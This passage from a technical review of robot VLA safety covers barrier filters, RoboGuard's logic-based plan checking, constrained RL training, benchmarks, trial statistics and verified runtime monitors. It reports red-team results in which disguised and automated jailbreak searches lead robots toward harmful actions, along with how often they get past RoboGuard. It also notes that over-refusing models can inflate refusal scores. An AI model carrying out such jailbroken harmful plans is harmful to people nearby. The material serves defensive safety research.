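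*Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gu, Cheng and Gao, 2026) applies the same approach to two arms. Its VLA divides the work between the hands, a language model identifies unsafe positions and poses, and a barrier filter keeps the robot out of them. Brunke and colleagues assume that nothing moves except what the robot is handling. With two arms, one may hold the cup while the other moves the laptop, so the column would have to move with the laptop and the barrier condition would need the term for a moving hazard.

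No column prevents a robot from handing a child a knife instead of a spoon. The path can be safe in both cases, and the harm comes from the choice of object. Such mistakes are easier to catch by checking the plan, which names the object.

### RoboGuard: from general rules to a checked plan

RoboGuard, a system by Ravichandran and colleagues, checks plans that a language model writes as a sequence of skill calls. In advance, the owner gives RoboGuard a description of the robot's skills and a few general rules, such as "do not physically harm anyone" and "respect privacy". While the robot works, RoboGuard also receives a map that lists regions, objects and the connections between them.

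A second language model, which the paper calls the "root-of-trust" model, applies the rules to the map. It doesn't receive the user's instruction, so a cleverly worded request can't influence it directly. The model considers each rule in turn, gives a reason and writes constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen. If a person is standing in region 21, it may write

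G ¬goto(region 21)

which means "always avoid the command to go to region 21".

RoboGuard combines all the constraints into one specification, φ, and converts it into an automaton, a state machine that reads the plan one action at a time. If the automaton finishes in an accepting state, the plan satisfies φ and the robot executes it unchanged.

Ravichandran and colleagues describe the next step, control synthesis, as following the user's plan as closely as safety allows. But if the plan fails the check, their printed algorithm discards the whole plan and returns only φ. A robot can satisfy "never go to region 21" by standing still, so the team still has to obtain a new plan. The team also has to decide where the robot should wait so that it doesn't block a doorway.

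The proof covers only this second stage. It guarantees that the output satisfies φ, whatever plan the planner proposes. Whether φ prevents harm depends on the root-of-trust model and the map. In one physical test, Ravichandran and colleagues told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard had no relevant constraint and let the robot explore. Once the robot's detector added a person to the map, RoboGuard generated the constraint and blocked the next plan. If the detector had missed the person, φ would not have contained that constraint.

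The constraints also describe commands rather than the robot's position. The constraint above forbids region 21 as a destination, but the navigation software takes the most efficient route to any destination, and that route could pass through region 21. Another published constraint, meant to keep doorways clear, requires that a command to go to the doorway be followed at some point by a different command. A plan to go to the doorway and then answer a question satisfies this, although the robot never leaves the doorway. A team can avoid both problems by writing constraints about where the robot is and passing the forbidden regions to the filter that checks its motion.

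In simulation, Ravichandran and colleagues tried ten wordings of each of seven harmful behaviours in three types of environment, making 210 evaluations per attack. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Type of attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.25% | 0.1% |
| Fixed disguise for the request | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated search, prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
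| Search that sees RoboGuard's decisions | not tested | 2.5% |
| Search that also sees the map | not tested | 2.9% |
| Search that also sees the constraints | not tested | 3.8% |
| Search that sees everything | not tested | 5.2% |

RoboGuard allowed all the harmless tasks. Attacks succeeded more often as the attacker learned more, but the difference between 2.3% and 5.2% could be chance, since it is only about five successes versus eleven out of 210 evaluations. On a physical wheeled robot, the automated search succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it. With so few attempts, the true success rate against RoboGuard could still be as high as about 8%.

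The remaining failures probably come from the constraints, since the second stage enforces whatever φ contains. A further test supports this. In the office building, 4.3% of attacks succeeded when the root-of-trust model reasoned step by step before writing the constraints, and 12.8% when it wrote them directly. Making its output more random did not change the rate with step-by-step reasoning, but raised it to 25.7% without it.

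RoboGuard separates the rules from the user's instruction, but it is not fully independent of the planner. The planner and the root-of-trust model both use GPT-4o and read the same map, so a misleading label on the map could affect both. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would lead to wrong constraints. For the worst harms, a team could write constraints by hand and have RoboGuard add them to φ every time.

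### Safety around the model or inside it

Kim and colleagues conclude from such cases that one safety mechanism isn't enough. A motion filter can't detect that handing over a knife is dangerous in a particular situation, and a language model that can detect this is too slow and unreliable to prevent a collision. They propose a monitor for perception, planning and control, and two gates. The decision gate rejects bad plans and requests new ones, and the action gate filters the motion. Each part can be verified and updated separately, which matters when the rules change. For a rescue robot that searches for victims, for example, Ravichandran and colleagues removed the privacy rule and added one against obstructing first responders, without retraining anything.

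Kim and colleagues' position paper relies on argument and other groups' results. The tests of RoboGuard and the semantic filter fit its claim that different layers catch different failures. But nobody in these studies tested all the layers together, and each added layer can also block harmless actions.

The main alternative is to train the model itself to behave safely. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, do this with reinforcement learning that maximises task reward subject to a limit on the expected cost:

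E[Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ b

The cost c is 1 when the robot violates a safety rule and 0 otherwise, γ discounts later steps, and b is the budget. During training, a multiplier on the cost rises while the policy's cost exceeds the budget and falls when it doesn't. The training scenes come from a set of 150,000 simulated interiors and include narrow corners, fragile objects close together, dangerous equipment, objects about to fall, and obstacles that the robot saw earlier but can no longer see. Those out-of-view obstacles would be hard to handle for a filter that uses only the current image.

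The table compares the result with FLaRe, which trains for task success alone.

| Task | Success, FLaRe / SafeVLA | Average cost per episode, FLaRe / SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% / 86.5% | 12.4 / 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% / 92.8% | 7.1 / 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% / 63.7% | 43.4 / 8.1 |

Total safety cost fell by 84%, and success rose slightly on every task. These results are the strongest argument for training, because many filters reduce task success. SafeVLA also behaved safely when the task was impossible, with an average safety cost of 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe, which kept colliding with things. Zhang and colleagues also ran the trained policy on a physical robot, in one pick-up task.

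The method isn't designed to guarantee safety, and the evidence doesn't support a guarantee. Zhang and colleagues set the budget at 20% of FLaRe's safety cost, so the training permits some violations. The limit also applies to an average. Leaving discounting aside, a policy meets a budget of 2 if 98 runs are clean and two have 100 violations each. Safety also depends on what the training scenes contain. Training in single rooms without the special hazards raised the safety cost of finding an object from 1.9 to 5.0. Changing the colours in the test scenes raised the safety cost of the combined task from 9.0 to 15.3. Kim and colleagues argue that real-world training data rarely contain catastrophic failures, and these results suggest that such a gap could make a policy less safe.

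*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) improves on this method, again without a filter at run time. During training, a second network estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from its current state. The policy learns only from the task reward if the robot can, and learns only to recover if it can't. Across five simulated environments, the share of episodes in which the robot completed the task without a violation was on average 13 percentage points higher than with SafeVLA. The paper reports a 57% lower safety cost, but the costs in its results table give an average reduction of about 47%.

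In the navigation test from the SafeVLA benchmark, a barrier method that learns from images had a slightly lower cost than ShieldVLA (1.22 against 1.44) but far fewer safe successes (24% against 68%). This is a warning that a filter can reduce performance. However, the barrier was learned and still allowed violations, so the comparison doesn't show how a filter with a valid proof would perform. ShieldVLA's rate of safe success ranged from 32% to 68%, which is too low for a robot that works near people.

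Hu and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, object that training alone enforces no limit while the robot is running. *Physical AI* agrees that the two common training methods don't guarantee the safety of any single trajectory, but adds that they reduce unsafe proposals, so a filter needs to intervene less often. Training and filtering therefore work well together, because a policy that rarely proposes unsafe actions will seldom end up in the unfamiliar positions that a filter's corrections can cause. If an attacker controls the proposals, training offers no assurance, and only the constraints outside the model still hold. But training may be the only protection against harms that nobody has managed to write down as a constraint.

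## Testing the assembled system and stating what was shown

Once a team has chosen its constraints, it has to check whether the finished robot meets the seven assumptions behind its guarantee. For each assumption, the team needs evidence, a test that could refute it, and a planned response for when it fails in use.

The table fills this in for a hypothetical kitchen arm. The arm's guarded parts move at up to 0.25 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². The filter updates every 50 milliseconds with α = 5 per second, and the motors may execute each command one step late. The claim covers objects that move at up to 50 mm/s and that the cameras locate to within 20 mm. A separate laser scanner stops the arm when a person comes near.

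| Assumption | Evidence before use | Test that could refute it | Response when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Motion model and disturbance bound are right | Tracking error stays below 0.02 m/s in logged runs with the filter on | Heaviest permitted object at top speed, with the arm fully extended | Brake, then raise the bound before restarting |
| 2. Modelled shapes contain robot and hazard | A motion-capture system confirms the 20 mm error bound | Clear glass, a half-hidden glass, an object that slips in the gripper | Brake and detect again, or don't start |
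| 3. Robot starts in the safe set | The software computes h at the start and after every grasp | Start 5 mm from the glass, or shift the hazard estimate by 5 cm during a run | Refuse to start, or retreat slowly |
| 4. A permitted action exists | The solver finds one in sampled states with all motor limits included | Hazards on both sides, or one that approaches when the arm is near a joint limit | Relax the constraint within a limit, then brake |
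| 5. The condition holds between updates | The longest measured delay from camera to motor fits the margin | Overload the computer, drop camera frames, withhold the VLA's next chunk | A separate timer brakes the arm |
| 6. No command bypasses the filter | Every motor command matches a filter output | Crash the filter, run the recovery routine, send a command from the VLA's computer | The motor controller rejects the command and brakes |
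| 7. The safe set describes the harm | Users and engineers agree on a list of harms | A cup of water above a laptop, or a bowl that the arm pushes into the glass | Stop the task, add a constraint, repeat the tests |

The team should cause these failures on purpose, with a foam copy of the glass where possible, because ordinary runs may never produce them.

The numbers depend on one another. The one-step delay limits α to 5, and with α at 5, the filter requires a deceleration of 1.25 m/s² at top speed, which the brakes can supply. A new VLA can also affect more of the assumptions in the table than you would expect from the proof. It may load the computer more heavily (assumption 5) or move the arm in ways that the earlier tracking-error measurements didn't cover (assumption 1).

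### What to log and report

The filter's own h can't serve as the collision record, because it comes from the same estimates that steer the arm. Simulators can also flag false collisions. MuJoCo, the simulator behind SafeLIBERO, calculates contact from simplified shapes that can extend beyond the visible object. When Wilkinson and colleagues checked the flagged collisions, 89% of those from the unfiltered model were real, compared with only 41% of those from the model with their filter. Counting every flagged collision would have made the filter look worse than it was. A team should check a sample of flagged collisions by hand, separately for filtered and unfiltered runs.

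The severity of a collision also matters. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores simulated runs afterwards for excessive contact, disturbed bystander objects, an unstable held object and contact between parts of the robot. All of these can happen in a run that counts as a success. Changing the threshold for counting a collision can also change a comparison. On the static benchmark, Agarwal found that guarding the forearm and wrist reduced collisions by 6.12 percentage points with a threshold of 1 mm of push, and by 5.12 points with a threshold of 10 mm.

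Separate rates for collisions and task success hide how the two combine. Agarwal's percentages for the same benchmark correspond to these counts out of 1,600 episodes:

| Outcome | No filter | Filter on gripper, wrist and forearm |
|---|---|---|
| Completed without a collision | 241 | 846 |
| Completed with a collision | 719 | 140 |
| Not completed, no collision | 24 | 351 |
| Not completed, with a collision | 616 | 263 |

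The filter changed the outcome of hundreds of episodes, but the number of task successes stayed about the same (960 against 986). The filter more than tripled the number of safe successes. It also left 351 episodes safe but unfinished, and those are the ones to examine for stalls and unfamiliar positions.

Every total should include the trials in which the filter was inactive, as Agarwal's do. Suppose the detector finds no hazard in 100 of 1,000 trials, so the filter never switches on, and 60 of those trials end in a collision, as do 45 of the other 900. The system's collision rate is then 10.5%. Leaving out the inactive trials would give 5%, which is the rate for a robot whose detector never misses a hazard.

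The share of steps that the filter corrects measures how much it intervenes, but not whether it helps. An evaluation also needs to count infeasible steps separately and report how many runs contain at least one, because a tiny share of steps can affect many runs.

A report should give the longest delay observed, not just the average, and describe what the arm does when a command arrives later than that. Agarwal's whole system averages 20.3 milliseconds of computation per 50-millisecond step, but if the control loop waits for the VLA, it stalls for 177 milliseconds at the end of each chunk. Even a 99th percentile leaves out one step in a hundred, or one every five seconds at 20 steps per second.

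### What a number of trials can support

Suppose the arm completes 1,600 independent trials without a collision. If its true collision rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1600. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1600) ≈ 0.19%

For small rates, three divided by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. A robot that does 200 such tasks a day would collide about every two or three days at this rate, so even 1,600 trials without a collision may not be enough evidence for a busy kitchen.

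The trials in a benchmark are rarely independent. SafeLIBERO's 1,600 episodes come from only 32 scenes, and a filter that guards the wrong object in one arrangement will probably do so in other arrangements of the same scene. In the extreme case, where all 50 arrangements of each scene have the same outcome, the test contains only 32 independent results and the upper bound rises from 0.19% to 8.9%.

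Episodes in the same scene aren't independent, so Agarwal averages the results within each scene and compares the scene averages. Agarwal also runs every configuration on the same episodes, so that none gets easier scenes than another. Wilkinson and colleagues report that their filter avoids collisions in 91.2% of episodes, plus or minus 1.4 points, but their formula treats all the episodes as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

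A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that two systems perform equally well. Around moving hazards, task success was 62.93% without Agarwal's filter and 61.38% with it. The difference was not significant, but the result also failed Agarwal's equivalence test, which requires the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie within three percentage points of zero. The filter may therefore reduce task success noticeably, by an amount the experiment was too small to measure.

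Tests on physical robots are usually much smaller. Agarwal's physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter (exact 95% interval for the contact rate, about 4% to 46%) and in 11 of 16 without it (about 41% to 89%). The improvement is fairly convincing, because a gap at least this large would occur only about 1% of the time if the filter made no difference. But this calculation also assumes independent episodes, and there were only four tasks with four episodes each. The test supports the claim that the filter helped in those tasks, but it provides little evidence about how often the arm would touch a hazard.

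Neither result carries over to new scenes. A confidence interval accounts for sampling error within the population from which the trials were drawn. If 2% of kitchens contain a transparent jug that the detector always misses, but none of the test scenes does, repeating the trials in those scenes would never reveal the problem. Developers also choose benchmark scenes rather than drawing them at random, and they may tune their filter on the same scenes they later report results on.

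To make a claim about new kitchens, a team has to sample kitchens. If it picks 59 at random, runs the same set of tasks in each and sees no collision, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the kitchens it sampled from would produce a collision in that test. Running more trials in each kitchen makes the test stricter but isn't a substitute for testing in more kitchens.

### LIBERO-Safety

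A benchmark can at least test a model on hazards that its training left out. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 75 simulated tasks in five suites, each with three levels of five tasks. Level 0 is the basic version, level 1 usually moves the objects or sets the obstacle in motion, and level 2 adds something unfamiliar, such as a new obstacle or a reworded instruction.

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations of the physical tasks at levels 0 and 1, keeping level 2 out of the training data. A motion planner generated the demonstrations from a few gripper poses that a person set for each task. This method took a person 1.8 minutes per task, compared with 7.4 minutes for steering the arm by hand.

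Each task ran 10 times with each of three random seeds. Any safety violation ended the episode as a failure, so the benchmark's success rate counts only episodes completed without a violation. Cui and colleagues also report the collision rate, execution time and smoothness of motion. The table gives success rates for the two best models at levels 0, 1 and 2.

| Suite | What the robot has to do | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
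|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | Hold an object by a safe part | 78.7 / 59.3 / 35.3% | 64.7 / 51.3 / 19.3% |
| Human interaction | Work with a simulated person | 84.7 / 88.7 / 83.3% | 74.7 / 85.3 / 73.3% |
| Tabletop avoidance | Avoid clutter on the table | 58.0 / 62.7 / 56.7% | 55.3 / 48.7 / 52.7% |
| Hand avoidance | Avoid a hand that holds an object | 55.3 / 58.7 / 51.3% | 50.7 / 54.7 / 50.0% |

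Averaged over these 12 settings, π0.5 succeeded in 64% of episodes and the original OpenVLA in 8%. Cui and colleagues report that several models collapsed almost completely at level 2. The sharpest falls were in grasping, where OpenVLA-OFT dropped from 79.3% at level 1 to 1.3% at level 2. In the two avoidance suites, most models' success rates changed by less than 10 points. The levels aren't a reliable scale of difficulty, since π0.5 did better at level 1 than at level 0 in three of the four suites.

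Most failures happened without a collision. In hand avoidance at level 2, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of episodes and collided in 10.0%, so nearly 39% failed in some other way. The arm hesitated, swung back and forth until time ran out, got into positions it couldn't leave, or picked up the wrong object. Preventing every collision could raise success by at most 10 percentage points. A motion planner with exact knowledge of the scene succeeded in 87.0% of episodes without any collisions, which suggests most of the tasks were physically possible.

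That 10% is far below the unfiltered π0.5's collision rates of roughly 80% on SafeLIBERO. Training on collision-free demonstrations probably helps, but the scenes and collision rules differ too much for a direct comparison.

The evidence that more demonstrations improve safety is weaker. Increasing them from 50 to 500 per task reduced the collision rate from 12.7% to 10.0%. Each rate comes from 150 episodes (five tasks, 10 trials and three seeds), so the difference is about four collisions. Rearranging the objects in tabletop avoidance raised the collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%, the largest increase among the changes that Cui and colleagues tried. A filter that measures obstacle positions afresh could help with this kind of change.

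The fifth suite measures how often a model refuses an unsafe instruction given with a picture, and involves no motion. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of openly malicious instructions, 40% of those with a physical hazard and 20% of those with a subtle trap. RynnBrain-CoP, which reasons in explicit steps, refused 56%, 72% and 36% respectively. Cui and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning is essential, but the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish that. The suite also needs a control test with harmless instructions, because a model that refuses everything would score 100%.

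Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation can't fully reproduce real contact, hardware delays or unpredictable people. A team could run its filter on the benchmark to find problems early, but the tests in the evidence table still need the physical arm.

### From a verified model to running code

A safety proof covers a mathematical model that uses exact real numbers and represents the controller as a formula. Trials test the program that runs on the robot. A sign error in that program can make the robot unsafe even though the proof still holds. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that the robot can also be unsafe despite the proof if the model doesn't fit it (assumption 1).

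*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives run-time checks from a verified model and proves them correct. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends this proof down to the machine code.

Their example is a small robot in a corridor. Let d be the distance to the nearest obstacle, V the top speed and ε the longest time between two decisions. If d ≥ εV, the model lets the robot choose any speed up to V, because it can't reach the obstacle before its next decision. Otherwise it must stop. ModelPlex turns this into a check on each proposed speed v:

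(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v ≤ V) or v = 0

With V = 25 cm/s and ε = 0.22 s, the robot may keep driving only if it has at least 5.5 cm of room. If a proposal fails this check, the robot stops, and the proof shows that stopping always passes.

A further check compares the world with the model after each movement. If t is the time since the last decision, it requires

t ≤ ε and d ≥ v(ε − t)

Suppose the robot chose 20 cm/s and measures again after 0.12 seconds. It then needs at least 2 cm of room. If someone has pushed a box towards it and only 1 cm remains, the check fails. The check doesn't require the robot to follow its predicted path exactly, so small deviations don't trigger a false alarm. It also catches a decision that comes too late (assumption 5). Once the check fails, the real world no longer matches the model, and no proof covers what happens next. The program raises an alarm and hands control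 to an unverified recovery routine.

The proof also has to account for how computers store numbers. VeriPhy represents each quantity by a lower and an upper bound, both 32-bit integers, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown. If the computed distance lies between 54 and 56 mm and the limit is 55 mm, the result is unknown, and the robot stops. CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, then turns the program into machine code.

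Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on a physical robot with a faulty controller that jumped to top speed near an obstacle. The stop took effect about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot came to rest about 2.6 cm from it.

The proof still relies on unverified parts, including the sensor and motor drivers, the solvers for real arithmetic and the memory separation between the checker and the untrusted controller. It also assumes exact sensor readings. Bohrer and colleagues added a margin for the laser sensor's possible 3 cm error, but the sensor detected only about 94% of obstacles, so the verified code has the same weakness as a filter with an unreliable detector.

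For an arm, the most useful part of this method may be that it separates finding an action from checking it. A barrier filter's solver is a large numerical program that returns approximate answers, but a team doesn't have to verify it. A much smaller verified program can insert the returned command into each constraint and brake unless every constraint definitely holds. That program would still need a calculation of the arm's geometry that has been proved correct, which is much harder than calculating one distance in a corridor. The VeriPhy paper's examples are the small robot, a train controller and motion with controlled acceleration.

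Later work extends the method. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) adapts ModelPlex to systems whose sensors reveal only part of their state. According to the project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a follow-up supports a wider range of models, and the same group has published a safety net for ground robots that follow waypoints. *HELIX* (2026) also provides a proof of correctness, for compiling control systems to LLVM IR, an intermediate language that many ordinary compilers use.

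### Ratings and law

A factory robot also has to meet formal safety rules. The international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218:2025, which has one part for the robot and another for the application around it. Safety functions, such as a stop when someone opens a gate, need a reliability rating. Engineers commonly rate them under ISO 13849-1, which defines performance levels from a to e. Level d, often required for robots, means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average.

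Testing alone can't establish such a rate, because it would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years on one robot. 1,600 clean trials of 30 seconds each amount to 13 hours, which supports an upper bound of about 0.22 failures per hour, more than 200,000 times too high. Engineers therefore work out the rating from component failure rates, redundancy and automatic self-tests, and use separate procedures to prevent design faults. A detector's failure to see clear glass is closer to a design fault than to wear, so adding an identical detector wouldn't help.

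A filter that depends on a learned detector could in principle serve as a rated safety function if the team could justify a failure rate for the detector in the robot's working conditions and reliably notice when it fails. None of the VLA filters in the studies above comes close to meeting these requirements. For now, it seems better to keep the learned detector out of the rated function. Certified hardware can limit the arm's speed, keep it out of fixed zones and stop it when a laser scanner detects a person, while the learned filter works within those limits. If the filter fails, the arm may break the glass, but the rated functions still protect the person.

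The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), due to apply from January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partly "self-evolving" behaviour. A detector that keeps learning in use clearly raises this issue. It is less clear whether a detector with fixed weights counts as self-evolving, so a manufacturer should settle the question with an assessment body early in the design.

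The US defence research agency DARPA is funding work on how to assure such robots in a programme called SAFRON (Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments). It covers robots that use foundation models to follow spoken or written directions in places nobody has prepared for them. DARPA considers current assurance methods inadequate for these robots, and the behaviours it wants to prevent include hallucination, false confidence and manipulation through jailbreaks. The call for proposals closed on 13 January 2025, and DARPA lists the work as under way.
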